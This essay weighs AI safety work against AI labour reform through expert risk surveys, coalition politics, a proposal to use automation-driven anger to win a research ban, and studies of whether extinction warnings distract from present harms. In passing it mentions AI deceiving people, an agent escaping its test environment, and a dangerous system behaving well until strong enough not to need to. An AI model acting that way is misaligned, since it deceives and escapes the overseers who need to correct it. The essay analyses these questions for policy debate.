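In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate, on the same scale, the dangers that AI safety addresses and those that reform addresses. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

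The list had 24 risks. For each one within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might do by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparably large damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts answered once assuming no new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

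Without new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The five they rated most severe overall were:

- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design (21.5%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (21%)
- concentration of power (18%)
- competition between developers (16.6%)
- false information (12.8%)

Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic precautions. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while concentration of power was at 11%, the same as inequality and unemployment. AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, the classic fear of safety researchers, was at 9%.

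This result challenges the view that only safety work deals with enormous dangers, but much of it is due to how the study defines a catastrophe. The scale treats a loss of $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 a death. At Jones's figure of $10 million a life, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion. One of the experts objected that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries being out of work for a year would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The top level also covers everything from a million deaths to the end of humanity, so the study can't test Bostrom's claim that the very largest losses far outweigh the rest.

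Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. A gap between 9% and 11% means little in answers like these. The researchers also didn't ask which remedies would work, so the study gives no value of *x* for either cause.

### Losses that last

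A parliament can repeal a bad labour law, but only if the people it hurts still have enough power to influence parliament. Much of workers' power comes from being needed, since a strike only works if the employer can't do without the strikers. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread as widely as it is because economies and states depend on people's labour, thinking and consent. As AI replaces these, strikes, consumer boycotts and even votes may lose their force. One of the experts called the concentration of power perhaps the most "stubbornly persistent" risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

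A permanent loss of this kind might count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which includes futures in which humanity survives and masters its technology, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. Most labour losses fall far short of that. A government can replace a bad retraining scheme, and wages can recover, although that does little for someone who lost her job at 58. The claim that labour losses are reversible therefore holds for ordinary policy mistakes, but not for the outcome that many reformers fear most.

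### Is safety still neglected?

80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, published a profile called *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. In the discussion that followed, its author described AI safety as "hugely neglected" outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He gave this as a key reason the work seemed so useful.

The AI safety field has grown quickly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts it at about 400 full-time workers in 2022. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, it grew roughly thirtyfold, from a few dozen people in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. If every doubling of a field brings the same amount of progress, someone who joins after it has grown thirtyfold adds a thirtieth as much as someone who joined before. Nobody knows whether safety research follows that pattern, but if its neglect was a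 strong reason to work on it in 2017, that reason must be weaker now.

A thousand people is still very few if the danger is anything like as large as Bostrom or Jones suppose, and Growiec and Prettner put spending on safety at close to zero per cent of the world's output. The labour movement is huge by comparison, but most of it doesn't work on AI. Of the 272 experts in the Delphi study, 125 claimed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals and only 66 in inequality and the quality of jobs. This suggests that labour may be the more neglected subject among specialists in AI's risks, though the panel didn't include all of them.

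### Weights and aims

Anyone making these comparisons has to decide how much a lost job counts against a lost life. Bostrom assumed that value adds up across people. Jones's model contains a single representative person, so it leaves out inequality. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing their questionnaire on six people. Economists, philosophers and risk researchers made these choices. Each is defensible, but a warehouse workers' union might have chosen differently, and better estimates of the risk wouldn't settle that disagreement.

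Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work. In Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, he sorts such disputes by comparing the world to a ship. Rowers want it to go faster, through science and economic growth. Steerers look ahead and try to change its destination, and anchorers want to hold it in place. Others care most about equity, meaning fairer relations among the people on board, or about mutiny, meaning a challenge to who runs the ship.

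Safety work tries to steer AI development towards a good outcome. Most labour reform tries to make society fairer, and it comes closer to challenging the whole system when reformers object to the existence of companies powerful enough to decide what AI is for. Because these aims differ, two people could agree that the risk of extinction is 5% and still want the same foundation to fund different work.

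Only one of the two kinds of disagreement depends on how likely extinction is. Strong evidence of danger ought to sway Richards and colleagues, who thought extinction very unlikely, but Whittaker's complaint about whose suffering counts would stand at any probability. The case for putting AI risk first also depends on such estimates. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. Doubts about that risk would therefore make poverty, global health, climate change and AI's immediate harms relatively more attractive causes.

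Karnofsky favours steering, although he considers its record unimpressive and equity's very good. He cites civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid as equity's successes, but knows of few if any cases in which people foresaw a development more than 10 or 20 years away and successfully changed its course. He backs steering anyway because he thinks the most important events ahead, including advanced AI, are now easier to see coming. A reformer who accepts his account of the past but doubts that foresight has improved has good reason to stick with equity.

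## The view that the two causes help each other

People who rank the dangers of AI differently can still want the same law. A safety advocate who fears extinction and a union official who fears layoffs might both want inspectors to examine an AI system before a company sells it. Some people on each side think such overlaps are common enough that the two causes help each other.

### Krakovna's analysis

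By 2018, Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was often hearing the distraction argument. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018), she answered it by asking whether the two kinds of work compete for media attention, funding or talent. She did not consider lawmakers' time.

Most money for research on advanced AI came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. They were unlikely to pay for work that applied only to current systems, so their grants weren't taking money from reform. Krakovna described the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Crowding out does depend on what donors would otherwise have funded, but this argument covers only donors already committed to one cause. A government research agency with one budget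 for AI's risks could still take money from one cause to pay for the other.

She argued similarly that people who care most about social justice will probably work on biased algorithms, while those who care most about the distant future will probably work on superintelligence. She also thought AI safety was too small to drain researchers from other fields, but the field has since grown about thirtyfold, which makes that point less reassuring.

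Krakovna made an exception for media attention. She thought "Terminator-ridden" articles about superintelligence had done her field great harm, because AI researchers dismissed the real arguments along with the caricature. She would have been happy for journalists to drop the subject and write only about today's systems. But her institute has since sought publicity, with the pause letter in 2023 and an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in early 2026.

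All this would show only that the causes don't interfere with each other. Krakovna argued that they also help each other because they share technical problems, such as interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. A hospital could use it to find out why software sends asthma patients home, and a safety researcher could use it to look for signs of deception. She also thought both causes would gain if AI researchers routinely cared about how their work affects society.

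### How one cause might help the other

Learning that a technology is dangerous in one way rarely makes it seem safer in others. Someone who learns that chatbots can deceive users may be more willing to believe that hiring software discriminates. But campaigners who raise five concerns at once take a risk, because an opponent can answer the weakest and ignore the other four.

The causes can also share legal tools:

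- **Audits.** An outside expert needs access to a system to test it for racial bias or for skill at designing weapons.
- **Incident reports.** A regulator that collects them could learn of a wrongful arrest or of an AI agent that broke out of its test environment.
- **Liability.** A company that must pay for the damage its product does has a reason to prevent damage of any kind.
- **Whistleblower protection.** An engineer could reveal a concealed safety test or a secret system for holding down pay.

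The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, shares some goals with AI safety advocates. Its AI principles include transparency and accountability, as well as stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, according to The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches "Workers First Initiative on AI"*.

But a shared tool helps both causes only if the law covers both kinds of harm. If auditors check only for catastrophic capabilities, they do nothing for a warehouse worker whose hours depend on scheduling software. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, has a deeper objection. He agrees that AI should be safe, but he urges people who care about its real-world harms to resist "AI safety" as a political label. He fears it will produce a bureaucracy of technical audits that leaves the companies' endless demand for data unchallenged.

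Safety advocates and reformers also face the same companies. Alex McCoy builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he calls lost jobs and surveillance "symptoms" of a set of billionaires having enormous power and no guardrails, a problem that people worried about extinction are also fighting.

The two sides can benefit from each other without an alliance. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the sceptical articles of 2023, later said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have repeatedly gained from each other's efforts since President Biden's executive order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

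### Where the aims part

An AI system can threaten jobs without threatening to escape control, and the reverse. In simplified form, a union and a safety advocate might react like this:

| | AI spares jobs | AI replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| **AI might escape control** | Only the safety advocate objects | Both object |
| **AI stays under control** | Neither objects | Only the union objects |

The two causes could support the same rule for robotaxis at first and later disagree about it. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, wants the federal government to require a human safety driver in each car, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Someone who cares only about accidents has reason to agree while the cars make dangerous mistakes. That reason disappears once the cars drive better than people do, but O'Brien's members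 will still need the work.

Conversely, a data centre that trains a dangerous model may not threaten any electrician's job, and building it may create hundreds of them. An alliance against AI in general therefore lasts only while both partners feel threatened, unless each also cares about the danger that worries the other for its own sake.

### A workers' revolt as a route to a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo propose the most ambitious alliance. They want a lasting ban on research into the most advanced AI, and they think anger about lost jobs could bring it about.

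They were responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argued that ordinary safety work might backfire. Each accident that safety researchers prevent is one fewer warning, and without warnings the public may never support a ban. Cappelen and his co-authors suggested it might be better to let accidents happen and then use them to campaign for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is morally acceptable to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never happen or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that letting the harm happen would lead to a ban. If an AI system killed a few people, the companies that profit from it could call the deaths a fixable glitch, and after a much bigger accident it might be too late to act. There might also be no accident before the final one, because a dangerous system could behave well until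 it was strong enough that it no longer needed to.

Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. Their alternative runs as follows:

1. AI replaces workers quickly across many occupations. Retraining takes time, and some people don't attempt it because they expect AI to take the next job as well.
2. Workers who have lost their jobs, or expect to, become angry.
3. Unions and economic justice groups organise them. Small businesses and employers' associations may join if AI threatens them too.
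4. Labour movements in different countries press their governments to sign and enforce a global ban.
5. Governments freeze AI at a level that no longer endangers employment, which also happens to protect humanity from extinction.

The plan depends on rapid job loss. If jobs disappear gradually, new ones have time to appear, politicians can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They therefore suggest that safety advocates might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that would soften its effects, such as labour protections and a universal basic income.

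They acknowledge that this could go badly wrong. Unemployed experts might turn to terrorism, angry voters might choose authoritarian leaders who won't cooperate on a ban, and instability might make nuclear war more likely. But they think a campaign to slow automation would fail before workers felt threatened. If it did succeed, companies could keep developing stronger models during the ban and release them all at once when it collapsed. On the ethics, they point out that we normally allow firms to replace workers with machines, provided the firms give due notice, because almost everyone gains in the long run.

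That defence doesn't fit the plan very well. People tolerate automation because they expect to share in the gains, but Sterri and Skjelbred want to stop it before most of those gains arrive. Until its last step, the plan also advances safety by harming labour, since supporters of safety would be opposing the protections that unions exist to win.

Sterri and Skjelbred see a related problem. Nobody can credibly lead a revolt against automation after doing nothing to prevent it, so some safety advocates would have to provoke the backlash while others befriended the unions. They leave open whether this could stay secret. (Publishing the plan can't have helped.)

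Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it has replaced many workers. They answer that investors will stop paying for bigger models unless companies earn money from the current ones, so widespread automation should come first. This is plausible, but a company with patient investors could keep its best system for its own research. They also expect that gradual change would prevent a revolt, and so far the change in the labour market looks more gradual than sudden. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI have done worse, while overall unemployment has stayed low.

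### Leicht's dilemma

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI politics, also expects jobs to dominate the subject, but he isn't sure that this will help safety. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, he argues that people notice when they or their friends lose work and vote accordingly, and that every party already knows how to campaign on jobs. It would then be harder to get headlines or time in Congress for other AI issues, so labour would crowd out safety, the reverse of the distraction argument.

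He wrote this early in 2025, soon after the first AI agents had appeared and while President Trump's advisers included several technology investors. He saw three options for safety advocates:

- They could ally with workers whose jobs AI threatens. This might win mass support for slowing AI down, but officials who favour the technology would stop listening.
- They could ally with the people who want AI to transform the economy, and argue only about how to do it safely. This would keep doors open in Washington, but a backlash over jobs could then sweep their proposals away as well.
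- They could stay out of the fight and offer technical advice to everyone. But a slowdown or an international treaty is politically expensive, and few politicians will pay for something that doesn't serve their own cause. A single safety group that took sides could also spoil the neutrality of the rest.

Leicht didn't choose between them there, but later that year he opposed a broad popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argued that most people would join because of jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, and that these concerns would take over. Safety experts keep changing their minds about which policies would help, but a mass movement's demands are hard to change. It would also be hard to tell whether the movement was succeeding, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling the way road safety campaigners can count deaths.

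He would prefer several narrow organisations, each representing a real constituency, and he lists labour as one possibility. So he objects to merging the causes, but not to a union backing a particular safety bill.

McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass some AI legislation and that the organised groups that take part will decide what it contains. Transformer adds that existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll. This gives safety advocates a good reason to look for allies, but also a reason to fear that those allies would drop safety demands first in a negotiation.

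Anger about jobs may not lead to regulation. In *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?*, Leicht thought Republicans might present AI as a trade in which office workers in Democratic cities lose jobs and manual workers elsewhere gain them by building AI infrastructure. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that even a small rise in unemployment could become explosive, particularly if graduates couldn't find a first job. If so, the revolt that Sterri and Skjelbred describe could start without mass unemployment. But governments would have less drastic ways to end it than a ban on research. Leicht tentatively favours subsidies for hiring junior workers, and he doubts that a pause in AI development would work, although a coordinated slowdown might.

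### What unions and safety groups have signed together

In October 2025 Tech Policy Press found that American unions had fairly consistent views on AI. They thought AI could raise productivity and benefit society, provided that workers had a say in where and how employers used it. Few safety advocates would object to that position, but it has little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

By the following March, the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI. Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the coalition wrote the declaration in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public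 support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

The signatories want AI's benefits to be shared broadly and decisions about how it transforms work to have democratic support, but they make no specific demands about pay, layoffs or collective bargaining. The unions therefore endorsed much of the safety agenda in return for general statements about their own. Meredith Whittaker and Daron Acemoglu, who had both criticised talk of superintelligence, signed too. But signing requires little of anyone, and people as far apart as Ralph Nader and Steve Bannon could agree to the list.

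That spring, safety groups supported a labour letter in turn. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO and several large unions asked Congress to put workers' rights and livelihoods at the core of any federal AI law. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for AI safety, also signed. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress.

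The letter doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, but its signatories also opposed the Trump administration's efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Both causes had their best chance of passing laws in state legislatures, so each had a selfish reason to defend the states' power to regulate AI. This looks like a bargain, though it could last as long as state laws are under threat.

### The teachers' union

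The AFT has gone further than the other unions here. In July 2026 its members adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a long resolution on bargaining rights, surveillance, children and a "tech tax" to pay for retraining and public services. The resolution doesn't mention extinction or the danger of losing control of AI.

In September the union's president, Randi Weingarten, spoke at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and the union published a column, *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). She said warnings that rogue AI agents could extinguish humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction" (quoted in VitalLaw, *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*, 2026). On 1 December, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until enforceable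 and independently verified safeguards exist. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems modify and improve themselves.

Weingarten's central demand, a pause on the most advanced AI systems, is one that safety advocates have made since 2023. She did complain that the race to build AI shows too little regard for workers' economic security, but the pause is hard to read as a disguised labour demand, because it would do little for a teacher whose school is replacing staff with software it already has.

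Her union still works with the companies she wants to restrain, training teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In March Weingarten appeared at an OpenAI event called *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026). In October the far-left World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacked her for agreeing a safety standard with Microsoft, which funds the union's training academy. Despite this conflict of interest, she called for the pause six weeks later.

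### Data centres and other refusals

Weingarten does not support a national moratorium on building data centres, although she appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for one. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, explains why many union leaders are reluctant. Without data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June 2026 would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. The data-centre boom has also allowed one electricians' branch in Northern Virginia to take on hundreds of apprentices.

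Construction unions have therefore lobbied against data centre moratoriums, and in March their national coalition announced a training partnership with OpenAI. They have allied with an AI company because the work is good for their members, whatever the finished data centres are used for. Tyler Turner, president of a union of office workers, argued in September that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes the same division between the desire for building work and the fear that AI will replace other jobs.

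The AFL-CIO has tried to avoid choosing. Its president, Liz Shuler, told Semafor that the country could have data centres that pay their fair share, use water and power carefully, and provide good union jobs. "We can have both," she said. A safety advocate who wants less computing power for training AI can't accept that compromise, because data centres built on those terms would add just as much of it. The split is also a problem for the revolt Sterri and Skjelbred describe, which depends on workers seeing AI as a common enemy.

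Sanders has tried harder than any other American politician to unite the two causes. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. He has also held a press conference on AI and jobs with the leaders of the AFL-CIO and the car workers' and teachers' unions. But Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers AI and labour, as saying that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some of them think such warnings exaggerate what the technology can do.

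The discomfort is mutual. Pause AI held a protest in Britain that February with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he fears extinction, complained afterwards of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he didn't want to support. Understanding AI reports that in a North Carolina primary the following month, a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders.

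## Is public attention a fixed stock?

If people had a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, every article about extinction would leave less for reform. Nobody has measured such a stock, but sociologists and psychologists have studied how a new problem affects attention to old ones. Since 2023, a few researchers have studied whether attention to one danger of AI reduces attention to the others.

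### Limited room for public problems

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), an influential account of this competition, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that the harm a problem does is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. Problems compete in "public arenas", such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations and campaign groups, and each arena can handle only a limited number at once. Members of the public also have limited time, money and sympathy left after dealing with their own troubles.

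All problems share an arena's limited capacity. A newspaper that runs a second story on AI has to drop another story, but it could drop one about house prices and keep the one about AI and jobs. The theory therefore supports Richards and colleagues' premise that attention is finite, but it doesn't show that reform loses attention as a result.

Hilgartner and Bosk also described a contest over how to define a problem, which fits the distraction argument better. If an editor sets aside one page a week for "the dangers of AI", stories about extinction and layoffs compete directly for that space. Attention in one arena also tends to spread to others, so the danger that gets the page may later get a legislative hearing.

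### Worry and attention during the pandemic

A related idea from psychology, the "finite pool of worry", is that people have limited emotional resources, so greater worry about one threat leaves less for others. Earlier research had suggested that the 2008 recession reduced concern about climate change in this way. COVID-19 was a harder test because it affected everyone's daily life so directly.

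*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was about as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

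People were about as worried about climate change during the pandemic as before, but they gave it less attention. In a collection of nearly 124 million tweets from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that the sharing of climate content on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% that spring. It recovered briefly during the autumn's wildfires.

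In the Twitter data, tweets containing "covid" made up 1.511% of the total. Even if every lost climate tweet had become a COVID tweet, these would have been only about a twentieth of the COVID tweets. The pandemic therefore took most of its attention from subjects other than climate change, yet the loss was severe for climate campaigners. Warnings of extinction from AI might likewise draw most of their audience from sport and celebrity news and still do real damage to a small cause, such as better pay for people who label training data.

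Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as COVID-19 took up more attention and caused more worry in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), drew on 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 took up more of the news, climate change and terrorism got less coverage, but the economy and unemployment got more. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so journalists could hardly cover one without the other. Readers may link extinction and layoffs because both are dangers of AI, but warnings about superintelligence don't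 cause job losses as the pandemic did. Job loss could therefore get more attention because of such warnings, as unemployment did during COVID-19, or less, as terrorism did.

Some evidence does support the idea of a finite pool of worry. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that people thought air pollution less risky during the pandemic, and that their lower exposure to it didn't explain the change. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed. But if AI follows the pattern Evensen and Sisco found, surveys of how worried people are could miss a large loss of attention.

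### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct test of the distraction argument, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), measures concern. It reports three online experiments run in 2024, with hypotheses registered in advance. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice.

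Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about present harms, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up two things, so in the second study they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the outcome would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). They used all three measures in the third study.

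The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
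| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, and the adjusted P values account for this.

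Three of the ten results are significant, and all three are increases. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from such harm. This effect was weaker in Study 3 and no longer significant.

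The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is awkward because believers in the distraction argument would predict it. Biased hiring may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The fall was clearly significant before the adjustment, and afterwards it misses the significance threshold by only 0.001. Study 3 had more participants and did not replicate it, but the two studies differed. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas those in Study 3 rated them all.

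Study 3's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely among Americans who read five headlines, but a fall of 0.1 is quite possible.

### Ratings without a trade-off

People can rate every danger highly, because rating one highly doesn't limit how they rate another. The distraction argument is about limited time and effort, such as the ten minutes someone spends on the news or the one letter she writes to her representative this year. A participant could rate job loss 8 out of 10 both before and after reading about extinction, and still write her letter about extinction rather than job loss.

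Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are weak evidence of people's priorities, as one of their own results shows. Participants gave existential risks about the same score for impact as immediate harms. They probably judged each item on its own and gave a high mark to anything bad, rather than believing that a catastrophe for humanity would matter about as much as biased software. The first two studies also included rankings, which required participants to choose between items, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

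The experiments also didn't test the effect of one story replacing another. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may take the place of one about wages. The control group read no headlines, so a comparison with it can't show the effect of that replacement.

Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage. By February 2024, participants could already have seen news about the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. If that coverage had already changed how people thought about present harms, it would have affected the control group too, and the experiments would not have detected the change.

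Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested a longer exposure to arguments about AI risk. They surveyed people at Harvard before and after about an hour of talk and questions on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares, who argued that it would, leads a research institute that campaigns on the danger. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points, and by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about it before. The survey didn't ask about immediate harms. It did ask whether extinction risk should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and 93% agreed even before the talk, but people could agree with that wording without giving any other problem a lower priority.

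In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones, which is a more cautious claim than the title of her paper makes. The experiments support her statement, but they provide much less evidence about which danger people will act on when they can act on only one.

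### An early test with real-world data

In December 2023, about six months after the distraction argument became prominent, a researcher in AI governance looked for signs of displacement outside the laboratory. The researcher was closer to the safety camp than to its critics, and considered five kinds of evidence:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order had covered present harms, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British summit pointed the other way, since three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
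- **Funding.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.
- **Followers.** Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of extinction coverage that spring.
- **Environmentalism.** Air pollution's share of deaths worldwide had fallen over the decades in which climate change became prominent, although it might have fallen faster otherwise.
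- **Searches.** Google searches for most present harms, and for the people and organisations that work on them, had held steady or grown.

The researcher also used the search data to estimate whether searches about existential risk affect searches about present harms. In the model, general interest in AI affects both. With general interest held constant, any remaining link between the two kinds of search should be the effect of the first on the second, provided nothing else affects both.

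The results were mixed. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Bender by 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for AI ethics by 0.1. For the other ten search terms, including algorithmic bias, the 95% interval included zero. These effects are modest, since a rise of 0.3 would move a typical week to about the 62nd percentile.

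Both gains were for critics of the AI industry, and both losses were for subjects they work on. This may be because journalists covering the extinction warnings asked critics for a reply, and readers then looked up the critics but not the subjects. Four changes are too few to establish this, and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The researcher called each strand weak and admitted that the model was inaccurate, because it probably left out other common causes. A televised Senate hearing, for example, might lead viewers to look up both extinction and copyright. The grants are also hard to interpret. A foundation can take months to decide, so grants made in August 2023 may reflect its priorities from before the warnings.

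The researcher thought the strands of evidence were more persuasive together and gave some reason to believe that displacement had not happened so far. But most are weakened because they compare reform's position with its own past, in a year when ChatGPT was raising interest in everything to do with AI. Even so, they make a collapse in interest or funding look unlikely.

### Swedish opinion pages

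News coverage matters partly because it shapes what the public thinks is important. In a classic study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the news media had more influence over which subjects people thought about than over what they thought of them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to Swedish newspapers. Sweden has a disproportionate number of prominent safety advocates, including Max Tegmark, the physicist who started the pause letter.

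A search for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI found 318, of which 74 were actually about AI. Three academics divided the 74 between them and classified each by whether it was mainly about a concrete risk in the near future, a hypothetical or existential risk, or neither. They counted 31 pieces on short-term risks, 11 on long-term risks and 32 with no central argument about risk. Both kinds of risk article became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those on short-term risks increased much more.

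Extinction risk clearly did not take over Swedish opinion pages. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, while politicians, non-governmental organisations and computer scientists wrote none. But the study is small, ends only months after the extinction statement, and covers what editors chose to print from outside contributors, not ordinary news.

Only five of the 74 pieces were mainly about the labour market, and 16 were about ethics, so the totals are less reassuring for labour reformers than they seem. Workers' concerns could lose attention to other present harms as easily as to extinction, and a count that groups all present harms together would not show this.

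One of the researchers, the computer scientist Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles, and her colleagues classified those two. The title of one translates as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". Such complaints are also part of the coverage, since a newspaper that prints a warning about extinction may soon print a reply about present harms.

### Polls that make people choose

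American polls from 2025 and 2026 give little sign that talk of catastrophe has reduced concern about jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports growing worry about job loss. Layoffs are an obvious reason for the increase, so the trend doesn't show how worried people would have been if they had never heard of superintelligence.

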